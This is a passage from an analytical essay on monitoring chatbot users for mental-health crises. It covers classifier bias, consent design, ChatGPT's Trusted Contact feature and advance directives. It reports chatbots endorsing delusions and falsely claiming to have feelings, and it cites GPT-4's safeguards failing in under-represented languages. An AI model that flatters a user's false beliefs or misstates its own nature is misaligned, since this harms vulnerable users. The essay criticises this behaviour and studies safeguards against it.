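Religious believers are a difficult case because the standard American diagnostic manual does not count a belief as a delusion if other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept it. A woman who writes that her dead grandmother advises her in dreams may belong to a community where this is unremarkable, but the classifier's only input is her sentence. Moore and colleagues exempt the common religions, which protects a Catholic who prays to a saint more than it protects a member of a small spiritual movement, whom annotators are more likely to find strange.

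An exemption for fiction would spare the novelist, but Mehta and colleagues report that some of the conversations in their nineteen histories seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into real delusional belief. A system that stopped checking once a user mentioned a story would miss those people.

Extra suspicion of people with a psychiatric history can be unfair, even though relapse is more common among them and a flag on one of them is therefore more likely to be correct. Somebody who has been well for ten years is still treated with more suspicion because of a fact she can't change, and she may discuss her old symptoms often, which triggers more flags. Xu and colleagues want systems to treat a user's own account of her situation "as evidence rather than as symptom". That seems right, although a monitor can't accept every denial, because many Koko users who denied being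 in crisis later reported using a crisis service.

No published study seems to have measured how often classifiers of chatbot users' states wrongly flag members of each of these groups. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) describe the harm in general terms in *Affective AI Safety*. They call the repeated misreading of a group's feelings an emotional injustice, and argue that the group's members may start to censor what they express. The available measurements come from related systems, most of them several years old.

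| Study | What it tested | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and colleagues, 2020 | A classifier for toxic comments, scoring from 0 to 1 | "I am a tall person" scored 0.03; "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.62 |
| Coley and colleagues, 2021 | Suicide prediction from health records, flagging the riskiest tenth of visits | It caught 62% of suicides among White patients and 10% among American Indian and Alaska Native patients |
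| Yong and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4's safeguards against harmful requests | They failed for under 1% of requests in English, and for 79% when the researchers tried several under-represented languages |

The toxicity scores are the closest to a false alarm about somebody's psychiatric history, and mentioning an illness was enough to produce them. The other two studies measured missed cases. Coley and colleagues' lower figure is imprecise because it rests on few deaths, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The GPT-4 result is also a reason not to rely on a safer model alone, because training can leave some users less protected than others even if nobody labels them.

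In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai and colleagues analysed Facebook posts by 868 Americans. Frequent use of "I" was associated with depression among White participants but not among Black participants. Models predicted depression poorly for Black participants even when the researchers trained them on posts by Black people, so collecting more varied data may not be enough to fix this.

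An overall false-positive rate can hide such gaps. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the healthy people in a group that makes up 5 per cent of users, and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Its overall rate is below 0.15 per cent, but the small group receives about a third of all false flags. A company that published only the overall rate would seem to have an excellent classifier.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that their labelling system is unfit for diagnosis, clinical triage, population screening or automated enforcement. Their sample was small and selected, and all its transcripts were in English. They warn that automated labels could stigmatise people and trigger inappropriate interventions or account restrictions. Before deployment, they want any safety system based on such work to have human review, a way to contest decisions, and tests for unequal errors.

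This rules out many of the things a dyadic monitor might do with a delusion label, such as ranking users for review or pausing their accounts. It still allows counting delusional messages across many conversations to find faults in the chatbot, which is closer to how Mehta and colleagues used the labels.

### Recognising a situation instead of labelling a person

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu et al., October 2026) offers a middle position between treating everyone alike and sorting users into groups. It argues that uniform restrictions take support away from isolated people and drive some of them to less regulated chatbots. It also argues that lists of vulnerable groups work poorly, because they can never be complete and they restrict people who are in no danger.

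Xu and colleagues propose that the system recognise vulnerability situations, each a combination of the user's condition, the topic, how the relationship is developing and the product's design. They describe five kinds. A physical situation threatens the user's safety, and an emotional one strains her ability to cope. A cognitive situation may distort her beliefs, an autonomy situation puts her control of her own decisions at risk, and a relational one makes her vulnerable through attachment. The system would adjust its reply to whichever are present.

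A monitor that models the user should infer only what the reply requires. For example, when a man asks a chatbot to confirm that his neighbours are poisoning him, the monitor only needs to recognise that agreeing would be unsafe, which is true whether he is ill, mistaken or frightened by something real. It doesn't need to decide whether he has psychosis. The monitor should also discard each assessment once the situation has passed, allow users to dispute it, and prefer mild and reversible measures.

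The proposal does avoid profiling for a request like that one, because the relevant facts are in the conversation and the system can delete them afterwards. The man might still feel patronised, but he can argue back, and nothing carries over to his next chat.

The claim is weaker for attachment. Xu and colleagues accept that dependence becomes visible only across many conversations, and they want systems to detect growing exclusivity, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and a shrinking social world. A system can't detect that Martin's social world is shrinking without keeping some record of how large it was. That record describes Martin, persists, and changes how the chatbot treats him, whether the company calls it a "dependence score" or an "ongoing relational situation".

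The proposal also keeps more of the old group labels than its slogan suggests ("groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do"). Group membership can raise a user's baseline protection before the system has seen any sign of danger. Xu and colleagues defend this mainly for minors, whose greatest risk may never show in a conversation. Once the system has identified a situation, membership can also make a reply impermissible or a referral mandatory. The system might refuse an older user with cognitive decline something that it gives another user in the same situation, which is hard to distinguish from the group rule that the paper rejects.

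If the company deleted every assessment at the end of each conversation, most of its response to acute danger, distress and false belief would still work. But it could no longer detect attachment early or notice that a user had slowly handed over her decisions. For those two problems, the framework is mostly profiling under another name, though its guardrails could still make the profile less harmful.

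OpenAI's safety summaries are an intermediate case because they outlast the conversation but record facts rather than a verdict on the person. "On Monday, mentioned losing a job and wanting to die" is fairer to a user than "suicidal", because a later model can reassess the statement. However, OpenAI's announcement describes no way for users to read or correct a note, so the summaries don't clearly meet the requirement that users can dispute an assessment. Xu and colleagues concede that current systems can't reliably do everything their framework requires.

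### Doing nothing is also an influence

The charge of paternalism seems to assume that a chatbot leaves users alone unless the company intervenes. Defenders of monitoring can reply that the chatbot is already influencing them. In the model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to their nineteen histories, at 30.3 per cent of the points where the user wrote, the chatbot's earlier endorsements raised the odds of a delusional message by at least 65 per cent. This statistical dependence doesn't prove causation. But if even part of it is causal, a company that leaves such a conversation alone is letting its own product keep changing the user's mind.

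The reply is strong against anyone who thinks the ordinary chatbot is neutral. It also implies that the chatbot interferes with Martin when it misleads him, rather than when it corrects itself. When it tells him that something stirs in it when they talk, it gives him false information, which makes a choice less voluntary in Feinberg's sense. If it later tells him that it is a language model with no secret to share, it is correcting its own misstatement. Martin's right to believe what he likes about observers and minds doesn't entitle him to a chatbot's agreement, and the company doesn't need to judge his capacity before it stops misleading him.

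However, the argument supports only changing the chatbot's replies, which a safer model could do for everyone, and perhaps telling users plainly that earlier replies were wrong. It doesn't justify pausing Martin's account, keeping a dependence score or calling his sister, because those measures go well beyond ending the chatbot's own influence.

We also can't assume that pushing back will help. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, and they measured only what followed a chatbot's endorsements, so their results don't show what follows a refusal or a correction. Xu and colleagues add that a colder reply can itself harm someone whose distress comes from not being believed. The chatbot might do better to acknowledge that Martin is frightened or excited, decline to confirm the theory, and ask what he thinks would count against it. He could then change his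 mind, or keep the belief and explain why, without first having to be classified as sane.

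## Designing consent

Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers only interference without consent, so a company could answer many of the objections to monitoring by getting users to agree to it. But people mostly agree to such things by accepting terms they haven't read, as Crisis Text Line's texters did.

People can forget how they answered even a short, separate question. At least one British university asks students at registration whether staff may call a parent or another chosen person if they are seriously worried about the student's mental health. Linton, Biddle and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers to students opting-in to universities notifying emergency contacts*, surveyed 2,637 students there some months later, and 54 per cent weren't sure what they had answered.

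The people who most need help may also be more likely to refuse it. Among students who remembered their answer, 53 per cent of those with moderate or severe symptoms of depression had agreed, compared with 64 per cent of the others. The most common reasons for refusing were that students didn't want to worry the person or preferred to tell them themselves. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman explains in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that people seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. A refusal may therefore be part of the illness, though some people may have sound reasons for not involving a difficult relative.

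The gap looks smaller in registration records, which don't depend on memory. *Notifying university students' emergency contacts in mental health emergencies* (2023) found that 91.2 per cent of 29,799 students at a UK university had agreed in 2020. Students with probable depression had 0.63 times the odds of agreeing, which would lower a rate of 91 per cent to about 87. Disabled students and lesbian, gay and bisexual students were also less likely to agree. Asking for consent leaves out some of the most vulnerable people, but most of the students with probable depression agreed.

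### Four permissions

A single "I agree" can cover four different things: reading the current chat for signs of risk, remembering those signs in later chats, letting a human reviewer read the conversation, and contacting someone. Many users would accept some and refuse others. A company can keep each one off until the user agrees (opt-in), keep it on until the user refuses (opt-out), or make it mandatory.

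| Permission | Opt-in | Opt-out | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the current chat | Covers few people if they have to find the setting | Covers most people, but someone hiding a crisis can switch it off | Covers everyone, including those who object |
| Remembering risk across chats | Users know about the record, but people like Martin may never agree to one | Most users have a record without realising it | Nobody can escape an old mistake |
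| Human review | Users know that a person may read their chat | Many users confide in the chatbot thinking nobody will | Reviewers can also examine threats to other people |
| Contacting someone | The user picks somebody safe | The company has to guess who is safe | The user can't keep a dangerous relative out of it |

Permission to read the current chat has the strongest case for being mandatory. A model has to read the conversation to reply, and laws in California and New York already require companion chatbots to respond to suicidal statements. The company can limit the intrusion by deleting the assessment of the user once the model has replied.

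Memory is better as an opt-in, because a stored note can affect a user for weeks after she has forgotten the conversation. In Europe, a company that relies on explicit consent to process health data needs the user to agree expressly, so an opt-out is not enough. Elsewhere, an opt-out is defensible if the notes cover only acute risk and expire within days. OpenAI's announcement of its safety summaries doesn't mention a way to refuse them.

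Human review and outside contact should be opt-in when the only person at risk is an adult user. They can't be opt-in when the user threatens somebody else, since the possible victim hasn't agreed to anything. OpenAI's police referrals fall into this second category.

Universities that ask students for consent to contact someone about them often reserve the right to do so without it. The University of Bristol's *Request Wellbeing Support* form says staff can call a student's contact in an emergency even if the student hasn't opted in. The University of York's *Trusted Contact* page describes an optional contact for worries about a student's immediate safety and a mandatory one for emergencies in which staff can't ask for consent. The Office for Students' *Implementing a whole-institution approach to mental health and wellbeing* describes a scheme in which students can withdraw consent at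 any time, but the university may still inform their contact if it considers this vital to the student.

Overriding a refusal is easier to justify for a university than for a chatbot company, because university staff can knock on the student's door before they call anyone, while the company has only the text. If the company wants an override anyway, it should say so when it asks for permission. Otherwise, a user who refuses will wrongly believe that her refusal is final.

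### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

OpenAI began offering the fourth permission to adults on 7 May 2026, through a feature called Trusted Contact. In the settings, a user names one other adult, gives that person's email address and preferably a phone number, and ticks a consent box. ChatGPT then sends the person an invitation explaining the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* recommends talking to the person first and suggests wording for the conversation.

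Nothing more happens unless OpenAI's software finds that the user may be discussing suicide in a way that suggests serious danger. ChatGPT then warns the user that it may notify the contact, and encourages the user to contact that person directly, suggesting ways to begin. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a brief notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. In it, OpenAI explains in general terms that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but shares no chat details or transcript.

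OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* promises that OpenAI won't send a conversation to human review or notify the contact without first warning the user. This is the best part of the design because the user learns of the possible danger the software has flagged and can call the contact before OpenAI notifies them. The published steps don't include a second message telling the user whether OpenAI sent the notice, which seems an unnecessary omission.

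The lack of detail protects the user's privacy but leaves the contact with a difficult decision. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises people to ask directly about suicide, to try another way of reaching the user if the first fails, and to call the emergency services if they think the danger is immediate. A user who chose a friend to avoid a police visit could get one anyway, because the friend was frightened and knew almost nothing. The user can reduce this risk by agreeing a plan with the friend in advance, such as trying a neighbour first.

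Either side can end the arrangement at any time. To correct a phone number, a user has to remove the contact and invite them again, and has no active contact until that person accepts. The contact also gets a message when the user removes them, so a friend won't think they are still on call, but someone trying to cut off a controlling former partner might prefer that the partner not be notified.

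Few of these details matter if people don't know the feature exists. In September 2026, the NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee found that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her, her editor, or several other users she asked. A colleague opened a new account, and neither the app nor the chatbot's voice mode mentioned it. When they asked the voice mode directly, it first suggested they were thinking of another app. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Trusted Contact wasn't yet available by voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts.

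An emergency is a bad time to ask users for consent. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. People who have lived with suicidal thoughts, in support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, also wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside found the steps simple when she tried them, but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset.

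OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. Bristol's scheme is also opt-in, and HuffPost UK's *How Bristol University Is Trying To Prevent Student Suicides* reports that 94 per cent of students agreed to it and that the university contacted the parents of 36 of them in one academic year. Bristol asks students at registration, whereas ChatGPT users have to find the option in a menu. The comparison is imperfect, since students know their university and have already given it a relative's number. Still, it suggests that a company can enrol most users without an opt-out scheme.

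If many users opted in, OpenAI would need thousands of reviewers to read the chats of every user who expresses suicidal plans or intent. A strict threshold for review would reduce the number of reviewers needed, but fewer people would get the help they had signed up for.

### Plans made while well

Psychiatry has more experience of consent given in advance. In a psychiatric advance directive, a patient who is well records what treatment and support they want if a later crisis leaves them unable to decide. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) tested these directives with 394 French adults who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been hospitalized against their will in the previous year. Half were offered help from a peer worker, a trained employee who had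 experienced mental illness, to write a directive and share it with their psychiatrist.

Over the next year, 27.0 per cent of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the control group, or about one person fewer for every eight offered the help. The share admitted to hospital for any reason barely differed (35.7 against 39.9 per cent), so the main change was that more people went in voluntarily. A review of five earlier trials, cited by Tinland and colleagues, found a 25 per cent reduction in the risk of compulsory admission.

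It is less clear that the directive itself reduced compulsory admissions. Only 55 per cent of the people offered help completed one, and 29 people used one in a crisis. Compared with the control group, 26 fewer people had a compulsory admission, so the directive would have had to prevent one for nearly all of those 29 people to account for the whole difference. The control group had no peer worker, so some of the benefit may have come from the peer worker's support or from thinking through a crisis beforehand, neither of which a form in a settings menu offers.

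The same trial shows how much the offer of help matters. People in the control group had heard about directives and were free to write one, but only 7 per cent did.

Several researchers want to bring the idea to chatbots. *Delusions by design?* proposes such a plan for people who already know they are at risk. Besides a record of past delusions and permission for the AI to step in, the plan might include early warning signs in the person's thinking, mood and behaviour, and a message from the user to their future self, as Sapatkin (2025) reports in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*.

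*The Agony of Opacity* (2025) proposes that chatbots offer a plan to everyone who starts discussing mental health or philosophy, because some people with no history of psychosis have developed it while using chatbots. The chatbot would first explain what support it can and can't give, then ask what the user is like in a crisis, what helps, and whom they are close to. Martin would have been offered a plan, since his first warning sign was a theory about minds. But the paper accepts that many people turn to chatbots because it's easy, and extra questions might put them off. It also cites interviews with users who felt rejected by safety measures they didn't understand, some of whom then found ways around them.

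*Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* lists difficulty getting hold of directives during a crisis as one reason they are so little used. Chatbots have one advantage over hospitals here, because a plan stored in the chatbot would already be where the user was writing.

### When the user withdraws consent in a crisis

An ordinary advance directive may not help someone who rejects it once they are ill. A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, is meant to solve this by having the patient agree in advance to compulsory treatment. The name comes from Homer's story, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song, and orders them to ignore his pleas for release. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient can't revoke the agreement in the circumstances it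 was written for, and that a member of the treatment team also signs it.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed 932 people with bipolar disorder, and 77 per cent thought self-binding directives were a good idea. Of the supporters who explained why, 89 per cent mentioned that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 thought their thinking in an episode could still be valid. Support among all patients is probably lower than 77 per cent, because only about 6 per cent of the people on the charity mailing list responded and the question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea".

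Patients rarely use these agreements even where the law provides for them. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, but van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, report that few people complete one and that compulsory care based on one is rare. They interviewed 21 people with experience of the agreements, who valued earlier help and a greater say in their care but found it hard to decide when an agreement should take effect. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* identifies a deeper problem, that doctors would usually enforce such a contract while the patient was still legally competent to refuse.

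Nadia, a hypothetical teacher with bipolar disorder, has had two manic episodes that began with her sleeping badly and becoming convinced that she had a mission. While she is well, she asks her chatbot to message her brother if this happens again. One night in March, she writes about her mission until five in the morning, then removes her brother as her contact.

If the company accepts the removal immediately, her permission is useless in the situation she gave it for, but if the company ignores it, software overrules an adult who may know what she is doing. She could be manic or have found out that her brother was reading her letters. A Dutch psychiatrist would meet her before deciding, but the company can't.

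A delay that Nadia chooses would be a reasonable compromise. While she is well, she could specify that removing her brother takes 24 hours, during which the company may send him one message if a reviewer sees the pattern she described. This is far less binding than an agreement to compulsory treatment, and the worst likely result of a mistake is an awkward phone call. The delay should be off unless she asks for it, out of respect for patients who trust their judgement when ill, and it shouldn't authorise the company to call the police.

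She would also need a way to switch contacts if her brother became dangerous. She could name two people in advance and switch between them immediately, though Trusted Contact allows only one. If both had accepted while she was well, she couldn't replace her brother at five in the morning with a stranger who believed in the mission. She could still open another company's chatbot, so the arrangement would work only if part of her wanted it to.

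### Teenagers

Trusted Contact is for adults, while ChatGPT's alerts about teenagers go to the parent who linked the account. For Amara, the invented 14-year-old, that parent is her violent father. Linton and colleagues cite a survey of 14,072 UK undergraduates in which 18 per cent never wanted their university to contact their parents, even in extreme difficulty. Undergraduates are older than Amara and may refuse because they value their independence, but a company can't tell from a refusal which young people have reason to be afraid.

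Amara could name another adult to receive alerts instead. Her father shouldn't be able to see or veto the choice, since he could use either to stop her. But if nobody checks her choice, she might name a man she met online, and the company would then be telling a possible abuser that she was vulnerable. It would be safer to let her choose from people or services whose role the company can verify, such as a school counsellor or a children's helpline.

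The chatbot could also ask whether it would be safe for her parents to know. A teenager who only wanted to avoid an argument might say no, and her parents would then miss an alert they should have had. That would be serious, but probably less harmful than alerting Amara's father, as long as a trained person still contacted the teenager quickly. At that age, it makes sense for the company to decide whether an adult hears about a suicidal crisis, and for the teenager to have a say in which adult.

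### Martin's three weeks, with permission

The scheme below applies these ideas to Martin, though no company runs it. On day 1, the chatbot tells him that it checks each chat for danger. It also asks him separately whether it may keep notes, whether a human may review his chats, and whether he wants to name a contact. He came to ask about physics, so he skips all three questions. On day 6, when he starts to write about minds and observers, the chatbot asks again. He agrees to all three and names his sister as his contact, and she accepts on day 8.

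| Days | What the company tells Martin | What he can see, correct or delete | What he can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | It checks each chat and deletes the result; everything else is off | His answers to the three questions, which he can change | Any reply that he thinks a safety check has spoiled |
| 6–9 | What the chatbot can't do, and what notes, reviewers and a contact are for | The wording of the notice that his sister might get | The same |
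| 10–14 | The chatbot was wrong to claim that it had feelings | The false replies, each marked with a correction | A correction he disputes |
| 15–20 | It has written a note: "Five nights online after 1 a.m. Says he gave up football." | The note, which he can amend or delete, and which expires after 30 days | A note that the company refuses to amend |
| 21 | A reviewer will read the chat and may message his sister | The notes behind the warning, and a box for his own explanation | The reviewer's decision, to a second reviewer |

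On day 21, the chatbot should ask what he means before it warns him. If he won't need the telescope because he has bought a bigger one, the matter ends there. If he avoids the question, the chatbot warns him, and a reviewer reads his explanation along with the notes. Afterwards the company tells him whether it messaged his sister. If he appeals and wins, it deletes the flag and tells her it made a mistake.

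Appeals need people to answer them. When Allan Brooks tried to report what ChatGPT had done to him, OpenAI's support team sent standard replies, some advising him to change his personalisation settings. *The Agony of Opacity* proposes a dedicated team that investigates such reports and explains to the user what went wrong.

One drawback of letting Martin see the notes is that he may stop mentioning football once he knows the company writes it down. He might also delete everything on day 19, and the note about the telescope would then look harmless again. The company should accept the deletion unless he had chosen a delay like Nadia's, because a note he couldn't delete would be mandatory monitoring, whatever he had agreed to on day 6.

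If Martin refuses all three permissions both times, the company can still give him a model that doesn't claim to have feelings, check its replies, and correct any false ones. The model can suggest that he sleep if he mentions in the same chat that he is awake at four in the morning. If he threatened somebody, the company could still refer him to the police.

On the last night, in a new chat, the model has only his request and the remark that he won't need the telescope any more. A good model might ask about that remark, show him a helpline and offer to help him write to his sister. It can't connect the gift with the three weeks before it, and nobody at the company can contact her. When he refuses on day 6, the chatbot should explain these limits in a sentence or two.
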